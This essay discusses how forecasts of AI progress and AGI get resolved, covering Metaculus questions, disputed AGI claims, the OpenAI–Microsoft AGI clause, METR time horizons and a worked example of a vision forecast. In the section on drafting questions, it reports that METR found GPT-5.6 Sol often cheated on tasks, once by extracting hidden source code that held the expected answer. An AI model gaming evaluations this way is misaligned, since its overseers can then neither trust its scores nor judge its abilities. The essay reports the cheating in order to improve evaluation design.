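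If a bet or scoreboard requires a one-word verdict on the claim that computers would be better than people at seeing by April 2026, "false" is the better verdict under the listener's reading. People in 2016 would have thought of counting as part of seeing, and the leading models still counted badly. A judge who records "false" should add that machines had surpassed people at naming objects, and should apply the verdict to the prediction in the headlines, not Zuckerberg's own remark.

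## Disputes over questions that had written criteria

Written criteria would have prevented most of the argument about Zuckerberg's remark, but people also argue over forecasting questions that had criteria from the start. They argue about which leaderboard counts, whether a model broke a rule in the fine print, or who decides, rather than about what "better than people" means.

### Image benchmarks on Metaculus

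In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. For one of them, forecasters predicted the best top-1 accuracy on ImageNet (the share of pictures a system gets right with a single guess) as of 14 January 2022. The forecast from 48 people was about 87 per cent, and Metaculus resolved the question at 88.3 per cent. Nobody had to decide what it means to see, but the result didn't show whether the winning system could recognize objects in fog.

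A model from 2021 had already scored 90.88 per cent on ImageNet, higher than the 88.3 per cent in this question. The State of AI Report used that record for one of its own predictions. The Metaculus question probably excluded models trained on extra data, a rule that appeared in the titles of several similar Metaculus questions. Somebody who read only the title of this one could have looked up the record, forecast 91 per cent and been wrong.

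The tournament also had questions about two indexes, one for image classification and one for object detection. An index combines several results into one number, so its value depends on every component and on the weights. The results of these questions are on Metaculus' own pages, such as *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2020), and also in a spreadsheet that Prieto (2023) compiled for *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. The two records don't always match:

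| Index and date | Metaculus page | Prieto's spreadsheet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2021 | 118.29 | 120.87 | 2.58 |
| Image classification, January 2022 | 121.13 | 123.71 | 2.58 |
| Image classification, February 2023 | 128.94 | 128.94 | 0 |
| Object detection, June 2021 | 121.81 | 121.81 | 0 |
| Object detection, January 2022 | 124.32 | 125.77 | 1.45 |

The gap is 2.58 both times, probably because somebody changed a single component or starting value that affected both results, and only one of the records includes the change. Two separate mistakes would be unlikely to produce the same gap. The object-detection question for June 2021 was also slow to settle, and Metaculus did not resolve it until 22 November.

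A gap this small can reverse the conclusion. The median forecast for the image index in January 2022 was 123.46. Progress was slightly faster than that according to the spreadsheet, but slower according to the page where Metaculus resolved the question, which puts the result at about the 30th percentile of the forecast. Two people who accept the same criteria could therefore disagree about whether forecasters were too cautious if they took the result from different sources.

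### A leaderboard that closed

Two more of these image questions are due to resolve on 13 December 2026, and both forecasts look high. For the index, the median Metaculus forecast is 204, with the middle half of the forecast between 176 and 247. According to the question pages, the index rose by 10.65 points in the 20 months to February 2023. To reach 204, it would have to rise by 75 points in the following 46 months, about three times as fast.

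The other question, which Metaculus lists as closed for forecasting, is about ImageNet accuracy, and the median forecast for December 2026 is 93.7 per cent. The relabeling study by Volkov and colleagues implies a limit of 91.4 per cent, so a model could reach the median only by also matching some of the wrong labels. If the question resolves near the forecast, the last few percentage points will be weak evidence of how well the model recognizes images.

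Finding the answer has also become harder. Forecasters in the tournament relied on Papers with Code, a website that collected the best published scores on more than a thousand tasks. Meta closed it in July 2025, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026). Its address now leads to a list of popular papers on the site Hugging Face, and the leaderboards are gone. Codesota presents itself as the successor to Papers with Code, so it has an interest in how people see the loss. But Coursera gives the same closing date and adds that the old data is still publicly available.

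The old data doesn't cover the 17 months between the closure and the deadline. OpenCodePapers still publishes image-classification tables, and a Hugging Face employee has been rebuilding leaderboards with AI agents that extract scores from papers. Neither has special authority over a question written in 2020. Metaculus could also go back to the papers, which were always the underlying evidence, but somebody would have to find them and decide which ones followed the rules on training data.

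### What the tournament's results were worth

Prieto's notes on the largest errors show that forecasters had trouble with sources even while Papers with Code existed. On Cityscapes, a test of labeling street scenes pixel by pixel, the score Metaculus used didn't match the one on Papers with Code, and Prieto could not explain why. The community's forecast had stayed below the website's record the whole time the question was open. On WikiText-103, a test of predicting text, the question's fine print restricted how models could be trained. The website listed models that broke this restriction, which made it hard for forecasters to find the score that counted.

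By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Overall, Prieto found no bias towards fast or slow progress in the forecasts. But forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. They also overestimated economic measures, though by little enough that it could be chance. One of the worst forecasts was for graphics chip performance per dollar in January 2022. Forecasters expected about 69 and the answer was 23. Prieto blames the error on the price spike after the pandemic.

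The finding about benchmarks is fairly fragile. Thirty-two of the resolved questions were about benchmarks, and progress beat the median forecast on 20 of them, fell short on 11 and equaled it on one. The results fell, on average, at about the 63rd percentile of the forecast, compared with the 50th for an unbiased forecaster. If the 32 questions were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 52 to 74, which only just excludes 50. But several covered the same benchmark on different dates, so they weren't independent, and one surprising paper could count two or three times.

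Prieto has doubts about the explanation that AI does surprisingly well on tidy tests while its effect on the world lags behind. One of the non-benchmark measures, the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, mostly covers machines that run simulations. Another, the number of papers published in six months, depends partly on when conferences take place. Most of the questions also came due before or just after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI's later *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found instead that median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate.

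Even the statement that forecasters narrowly beat chance was disputed. About 70 per cent of the forecasts scored better than spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. In a comment on the forum version of *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a Metaculus employee pointed out that a perfect forecaster wouldn't always beat that standard. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice gives 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 less than an even share of the probability. Those sums come up a third of the time, so the perfect forecast beats the even spread on only two throws in three. The employee also thought it unfair to compare the tournament's questions with others on the site, because many of the tournament's questions had closed more than a year before they resolved.

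### The "weakly general" AI question

In January 2020, Metaculus opened Anthony's question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which had 1,645 forecasters by June 2025. Anthony defined such a system as one unified system that can pass all four of a set of tests, each easy for a typical college-educated person.

| Requirement | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass the kind of Turing test used for the Loebner Prize's silver award | The contest no longer runs, but models have passed short tests of a similar kind |
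| Score at least 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Specialized models passed this years ago, and current general models very probably would |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | The score is easy for current models, but the limit on training data is almost impossible to verify |
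| Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Apparently nobody has published such a run by a general-purpose model |
| Do all this as one unified system | Plausible for the leading models, but nobody has shown it on all four tests |

In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest of this kind, and no program ever won its silver prize. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* recounts that in March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Those conversations lasted five minutes. It is a matter of judgment whether Anthony meant this kind of test, and what counts as "reliably".

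A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent on one large collection of these schemas, slightly below the threshold. Later models are much better at nearly everything, but developers have largely stopped reporting scores on this test because it no longer separates their models.

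In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored at about the 89th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. But the training data of any model trained on a large part of the web probably includes more than ten SAT exams. Read strictly, the rule therefore disqualifies the leading models, although they can now prove theorems that mathematicians could not.

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1980s video game in which the player must find keys and avoid traps, with few rewards along the way. Specialized programs explored it thoroughly years ago, but they needed far more than 100 hours of play. Forecasters in the tournament expected the best score without built-in knowledge of the game to reach about 1.5 million by February 2023. The question resolved at 43,791, the same as the year before and the lowest value forecasters could choose. The score may have stayed the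 same only because researchers had lost interest in the game.

One later result suggests that current models could do it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal. A judge could make a good case from this that the model would pass the Montezuma test, but that would not be enough to meet Anthony's criteria.

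### Who decides, and for which date

The question can resolve when somebody demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, or when developers confidently and credibly state that their system does. If people disagree about a particular system, Anthony and two AI experts decide by majority vote, and Anthony chooses the experts. This ensures that disputes can be settled, much like the panel method that Tetlock credits to Prelec. But forecasters also have to guess whether three people, two of them not yet named, would accept a five-minute Turing test or ignore the rule about SAT exams.

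The question resolves to the day the successful system first became public, not the day of the vote, so a vote in 2027 could produce a date in 2025. In June 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the date would fall before 20 November 2025. That day passed without a resolution, but a later vote could still set the answer to a date before it.

The median has moved back and forth:

| Date of estimate | Median date for "weakly general" AI |
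|---|---|
| June 2025 | February 2027 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 |

Between June 2025 and June 2026, the expected date moved 16 months later, even though AI systems improved quickly that year. It then moved nine months earlier within about a month. The 16-month delay would be strange if forecasters had been thinking only about what AI could do. Perhaps they had begun to doubt that anyone would run the remaining tests, or that anyone would ask for a vote.

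Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, had the same problem with a simpler rule. The creator of the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* promised to resolve it as "yes" if industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived. One trader bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. Another wanted to bet but would not accept industry experts as judges, calling them biased.

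### A stricter question and how people cite both

Metaculus also has a question about the first "general AI" system, without the word "weakly". Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, quotes its criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test, which may include images and audio, and in which the judges are told to unmask the machine with difficult questions. Passing once is enough if Metaculus' administrators consider the test well designed. The system also needs general robotic abilities, such as assembling a detailed model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car. It must average 90 per cent on MMLU, a large exam covering many academic subjects, with at least 75 per cent in each, and solve 90 per cent of the programming problems in a collection called APPS on the first try.

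The stricter question's tasks have to be possible for at least some people, while the weaker question's tasks have to be easy for typical graduates. In October 2025, the median date was June 2033 for the stricter question and October 2027 for the weaker one. By March 2026, the stricter question's median had moved to September 2032. Much of the gap of more than five years between the two questions presumably comes from the model car, because a program that surpassed every living scientist could still fail that task without good enough robotic hands.

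People who want a date for AGI often cite one of these medians without the criteria. Readers on forums about AI risk have complained about this for years. One objected that the weaker definition falls far short of "transformative AI", Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The complaint is fair, but the stricter question may not solve the problem. The creator of the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a rigid model unable to develop new abilities for itself could meet even the stricter criteria. Traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76 per cent, but very little money is at stake, and the outcome depends on whether the creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

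A date from Metaculus can also be too late for what a reader has in mind. If a company wants to know when software will do most office work, that could happen well before any AI system assembles the Ferrari. Each of the two questions includes requirements that are irrelevant to what most people mean, so their dates aren't a low and a high estimate of the same event.

### Claims that AGI already exists

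In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February 2026, philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and linguist Leon Bergen argued that the event had already happened. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Their evidence includes the Turing test result, gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and help with proving theorems. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that artificial systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards".

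The comment appeared while the "weakly general" question was still open, so general intelligence had arrived by the comment's standard but not by the question's. The four researchers require success at only "almost all" tasks, whereas a single unplayed video game is enough to keep Anthony's question open. A month before the comment appeared, the leading models had failed at counting blocks on BabyVision. Whether that counts against the comment depends on how much failure "almost all" allows and on whether counting blocks is one task or part of a whole ability.

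Some critics rejected the definition instead of the evidence. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) objected that a large enough look-up table, a list pairing every possible question with a stored answer, could in principle handle any task without being intelligent. Such a table could not exist in practice, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The objection is still valid against a definition, which has to cover imaginary cases, but it doesn't affect a capability forecast, because a table that did every task would make the forecast true.

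Another reply is that we shouldn't compare people and language models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. The reasoning is that we derived the idea of intelligence from human minds, whose workings we don't fully understand, while engineers designed language models and know the principle they operate on. This is also an argument about what intelligence is, so someone can accept it and still agree with Chen and colleagues about which tasks the models can do.

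In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there". AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition, test or threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. It therefore compared the model against many proposed tests. On ARC-AGI-3, the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software for connecting models to the test, and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The makers of the test warn that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

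The same review also questions which system should get credit for a result. Around the time of these statements, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the solution, and Astra had helped check it. This is evidence about what OpenAI can build, but it can't show that Astra is generally intelligent. Whatever the flaws in his other criteria, Anthony's requirement of a unified system rules out combining different models' results in this way.

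A question about what people will say is easier to resolve than one about whether they are right. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1 per cent chance that a major AI laboratory would claim that year to have developed AGI. Even this question would be hard to apply to Brockman's later remark, because he was the president of a laboratory but said he was speaking personally.

### When a contract depended on AGI

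Microsoft and OpenAI had to be more precise, because a declaration of AGI would have changed what Microsoft owned. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify who counts the work, how much of it is "most", or whether a system has to do the work or only be able to.

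In December 2024, the news site The Information reported a more measurable definition from the companies' 2023 agreement. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant could check profits, but the reported condition was the ability to generate them, which is harder to check. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence, because a company could earn $100 billion from a narrow program or lose money on a general one by pricing it too low.

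In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel prevented OpenAI, which stood to gain from declaring AGI, from settling the question alone. But it could act only after OpenAI made a declaration, so it could not establish that AGI existed if OpenAI chose not to make one.

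The arrangement ended before anyone could learn how such a panel would decide. In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, they announced new terms under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and Microsoft's license runs through 2032. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Less than five months later, Brockman said he thought AGI had arrived, but the companies no longer had to decide whether his statement counted as a declaration.

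### Six causes of dispute

These cases have six causes, and a question can suffer from several at once:

| Cause | Example | What people end up arguing about |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proxy | A profit test for AGI | Whether the thing measured is the thing they care about |
| Obsolete component | A Turing test modeled on a contest that has ended | What counts as an equivalent |
| Vanished source | Leaderboards on Papers with Code | Which surviving record to trust |
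| Hidden condition | Limits on training data | Whether the rule applies, and who knew about it |
| Untested system | A general-purpose model on Montezuma's Revenge | Whether success on a similar test is enough |
| Contested judge | "Industry experts" on Manifold | Who decides, and what they stand to gain |

An untested system is the easiest of these problems to resolve in principle, because somebody can run the test. But nobody may ever run it if it is dull or expensive, as with the contest behind Metaculus' question on adversaries. When a source has vanished, a patient judge can usually reconstruct the answer from the remaining evidence. More evidence helps less when the judge is contested or a component is obsolete, because people can know everything about a system's performance and still disagree about who should rule on it or what should replace the old test.

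A wrong proxy is different because it can do harm even when nobody disputes the resolution. Metaculus could settle the ImageNet question to everybody's satisfaction and score the forecasters fairly, and a newspaper could still report the number as a measure of how well machines see. Its readers would then be making the same hidden assumption as the more lenient judge of Zuckerberg's forecast.

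## Writing an AGI forecast that can still be resolved

A forecaster can prevent most of these disputes by making the choices that a judge would otherwise have to make later. It helps to make them in order, because each choice narrows the options for the next.

### Drafting the question

A forecaster should first state the decision that the forecast is meant to inform. If the forecast is "AI will match human vision by 2030", a museum that wants captions for its photo archive needs only an average score, but a warehouse company considering replacing its shelf checkers with cameras also needs the score on the group of pictures that AI handles worst. A stated purpose also helps a judge choose a replacement if part of the test becomes obsolete.

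The question should then specify the system, the people it must match, the conditions and the date. "By 2030" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, and a system on sale in December might not pass the test until March. The conditions include what the system may do to get its answers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the software tasks they can complete. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) put the model's score at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are discarded, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast with a median of 24 hours for the best score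 by the end of that year. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol fell well short of 24 hours or far exceeded it depends on how cheating is scored, which a question writer could easily forget to specify.

The next step is to describe the population of tasks well enough for a stranger to draw a second sample from it. When METR enlarged its collection of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for scores since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR (2026) concluded that it is important to define the distribution of tasks one wants to measure. Task writers shouldn't drop tasks that current models get right, because the score would then depend on which models they used.

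Question writers should also keep the test items unpublished. *How to game the METR plot* points out that every task in HCAST, the source of most METR tasks between one minute and 16 hours long, has a public description, so a developer could train a model on similar tasks or pay a data company to write them. A question writer can leave the items with a third party and publish only a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal any later change.

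A forecast that compares AI systems with people should use human results on the same items. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically has about four people attempt each task, but lacks a valid human time for 29 per cent of tasks and uses an expert's value instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would move the models' scores by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Such an error would therefore affect a question about the speed of progress less than a question about reaching a fixed task length.

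A forecast should also set a minimum score for the worst group of tasks. A system that scores 99 per cent on nine equal groups and 40 per cent on the tenth averages 93.1 per cent, and a system that is slightly worse than people at everything could have the same average. The forecast should define the groups before anyone runs the test, because someone who chooses them afterwards can split the tasks until a failure appears or merge them until it disappears.

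A forecast should name an independent tester with a fixed budget. A set of tasks can't reveal a weakness that its writers didn't think of, and a tester who searches for weaknesses will find more of them with more time. The tester also needs money for new tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that they were not enough to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Somebody should set the money aside at the start, or the test may never take place, as apparently happened with Google's bird-or-bicycle contest.

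The developer and the tester should agree beforehand on what the tester may publish. OpenAI could legally block any conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol's risks that depended on confidential information, though METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the main conclusions are public, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A judge can resolve a question without seeing the tasks, but needs at least the score for every group.

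A forecast question should name a judge, a fallback source and a rule for what happens if a benchmark disappears. Epoch AI's account of a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025 shows how much can change within a year. One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed the category in April, so the question had no answer. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the best score for 2025 was corrected from 66.3 to 72.6 per cent after the analysis was written. The correction would have changed the answer to a question about passing 70 per cent from no to yes. On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, the reported result came from a model tested on only five, and other models might have done better. A question writer can cover these cases in a few sentences by also setting a last date for corrections and saying whether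 an incomplete run counts.

Finally, the forecast writer can test the text on imagined outcomes. The clairvoyance test finds terms that need a definition, but a text can pass it and still resolve in a way that nobody wants. The writer can ask several people to resolve a case in which a system beats humans on average but fails the floor. If they disagree, the text still contains two questions. Another case to test is a system that exists but the tester can't use. For example, The Decoder reported in 2026 that the US government was blocking Claude Mythos 5 shortly after its release.

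### Task length at a stated reliability

A forecast about vision can use pictures with right answers. General intelligence has no equally obvious unit, and researchers have tried several.

METR uses time. It asks skilled people to do each software task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, t. It then runs the model on every task several times and fits a curve to the chance of success, p:

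ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A more capable model has a higher α at the same β, and β sets how quickly success falls each time the length doubles. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through p = 0.5, and the 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it passes through 0.8. For any reliability q, the horizon is

log₂ t = (α − ln(q / (1 − q))) / β

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. These are about 2.45 doublings apart, so β is ln 4 / 2.45, or about 0.57. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete a one-hour task about 66 per cent of the time. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.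 A forecast that AI will do "a day's work" therefore needs a reliability, which can change the date by years.

The horizon is the time a person needs for a task, and the model usually works several times faster. The success rate in a 50 per cent horizon is an average across tasks, so the model's chance on any one task may be far from even. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

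*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth later sped up, and by spring 2026 the test could no longer measure the best models precisely. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A forecast question about whether the horizon will pass 24 hours should specify whether the central estimate or the lower end of the interval has to pass it.

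METR responded in November with longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Adding such tasks makes the test more relevant to real research, but it also changes what the horizon measures, so anyone writing a long-running question has to specify which version counts.

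Equal increases on METR's chart don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian modeled task difficulty as a flexible curve in log₂ t instead of a straight line, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty may also rise slowly or sharply across some ranges of longer tasks, and nobody can know this before building those tasks.

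The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, though they were growing at similar rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that benchmark-based horizons at 80 per cent reliability are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, since Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from another index and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even if the comparison is wrong by a factor of five, a forecast about work inside companies shouldn't resolve on METR's tasks.

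### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as design, video and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as the one a professional delivered. At launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Because the index has only 240 projects, chance alone gives the top score a 95 per cent interval of about 35 to 48 per cent.

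This measure is closer to what most people care about than a set of puzzles, but human level on it is below 100 per cent. Suppose a second professional, exactly as good as the first, redid every project. If evaluators called a fifth of the pairs ties, the second would do better on 40 per cent and at least as well on 60 per cent. A forecaster who waits for 95 per cent is therefore waiting for a system far better than the professionals. To find the right threshold, somebody would have to pay other professionals to do the same projects.

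The index also leaves out work that requires talking with the client or cooperating with a team, so a system could saturate it and still do that work poorly.

### A profile and a combined index

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten domains worth 10 points each, including mathematics, vision and long-term memory. GPT-5 got 57 of 100 points in 2025, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. It got 4 of the 10 points for vision, where perceiving images and videos is worth 4, generating them 3, reasoning about them 2 and scanning a scene 1.

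A profile shows where a system is weak, so its domains are good groups to set a floor for. The total hides those weaknesses, because a system that couldn't see at all could still score 90. Each domain is also capped, so later models that prove new theorems can't score higher in mathematics than GPT-5, which already had full marks. The 3 points for generating realistic video measure something other than human sight, since few adults could do it.

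Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope k, and chooses the values so that the following formula fits the known scores as closely as possible:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

A model tested on only some of the benchmarks can still get a value for C, and harder benchmarks can replace saturated ones, so the index can keep rising after its individual benchmarks saturate. Early in 2026 it used 37 benchmarks, and the top score was 154. Nguyen and Fithian note that, in exchange for this flexibility, the number has no meaning outside the index. Nobody can say what work a system with a score of 170 could do. Adding benchmarks can also change old scores, so a forecast question has to name a version of the index.

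Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. The top two models had roughly equal scores on the index, but on this work Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent of the standard for employees and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged about 65 per cent. None of the six fully met the standard on any task. The index is useful for predicting the next benchmark result, but I would not use it to resolve an AGI question.

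### "AI will match human vision by 2030", rewritten

The warehouse company's version could read as follows, with real names in place of the two institutes and the tester:

> Title: Will one AI system match ordinary adults at everyday seeing by the end of 2030?
>
> Purpose: To help companies decide whether people or cameras should do routine visual checks.
>
> System: One AI system with its built-in tools, which any paying customer can use on 31 December 2030 and which costs no more per picture than a person earning $20 an hour. Each developer may enter one system, once.
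>
> Pictures: Photographs and short videos that people in 20 countries took in 2030 for their own purposes. A team that cannot see any AI system's answers writes 510 questions in each of ten groups: naming objects, counting, reading text, reading clocks and dials, judging distance, following lines, comparing shapes, telling where somebody is looking, following events, and seeing in poor light. Nobody publishes the questions before the test ends.
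>
> People: 255 randomly chosen adults, who each answer 20 questions, two from every group, with up to a minute for each.
>
> Question 1, average: Does any system score no more than 2 points below the people overall?
>
> Question 2, worst group: Does any system that passes question 1 score no more than 5 points below the people in every group?
>
> Question 3, tester: Does any system that passes question 2 pass a search for weaknesses? The tester gets 400 paid hours and may propose five kinds of everyday picture. A separate team writes 200 new questions of each kind without using AI. The system fails if, on any kind, people score at least 95 per cent and the system scores at least 10 points lower than they do.
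>
> Resolution: Questions 1 and 2 use one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level. Institute A runs the test and publishes every group's scores by 30 June 2031. If it can't, Institute B has until 31 December 2031 to do so, which is also the last day for corrections. If neither runs the test, all three questions are annulled.

Question 3 avoids the selection problem because its verdict depends on the new questions, not on the failures that the tester found.

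The margins are there because no test of finite size can show that two scores are exactly equal. Question 1 asks the evidence to rule out a system that is 2 points worse than people. If both sides have a true accuracy near p and the margin is m, each side needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

answers. For a one-sided 5 per cent test, z₁ is 1.645. For 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance that a system exactly as good as people will pass, z₂ is 0.842. With p = 0.95 and m = 0.02, n is 6.18 × 0.095 / 0.0004, or about 1,470 items each. A system that is really 2 points worse would pass only 5 per cent of the time. With 300 items instead, an equally good system would pass just 30 per cent of the time, and the question would mostly measure luck.

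This calculation assumes that mistakes are unrelated. If people and the system share half their mistakes, about 770 items are enough, because shared mistakes cancel out. But if people's accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 4 points and only 50 people supply the 1,470 answers, the power falls to about 65 per cent, which is the reason for asking many people a few questions each.

Testing the floor takes more items than testing the average. With a margin of 5 points, the formula gives 235 items per group, but an equally good system would then have an 80 per cent chance of passing each group and only an 11 per cent chance of passing all ten (0.8¹⁰). An 80 per cent chance overall requires a chance of about 98 per cent in each group, which takes about 510 items per group. The total of 5,100 is more than enough for question 1. A group in which people score nearer 88 per cent would need more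 than twice as many items.

Having many entries also makes a lucky pass more likely. If ten systems were all exactly 2 points worse than people, the chance that at least one would pass question 1 by luck would be about 40 per cent. A question likely to attract many entries should use a significance level stricter than 5 per cent.

Here is how the text handles some imagined outcomes:

| Imagined outcome | Average | Worst group | Tester |
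|---|---|---|---|
| A system leads people by 1 point overall but trails by 18 on counting | Yes | No | No |
| A system matches people in every group, but the tester finds that it misreads labels behind plastic wrap | Yes | Yes | No |
| One system passes on average, and only a different one meets the floor | Yes | No | No |
| The best system goes off the market on 30 December, and no other passes | No | No | No |
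| Both institutes close before the test | Annulled | Annulled | Annulled |

The fourth row may annoy people who care only about what is technically possible, but the company can't install a system that nobody sells.

Since a system can pass each question only if it passes the one before, the three probabilities can't rise from one question to the next. A forecaster who gives 70, 40 and 15 per cent thinks a system that matches people on average has a 57 per cent chance (40 / 70) of having no weak group. If a system then passes only question 1, the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.09. If the forecaster had only given 70 per cent to "AI will match human vision", the score would have depended on how the judge interpreted the claim.

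### The same structure for AGI

For AGI, paid work can replace the pictures. The title should name what the test measures, because people will quote it without the criteria.

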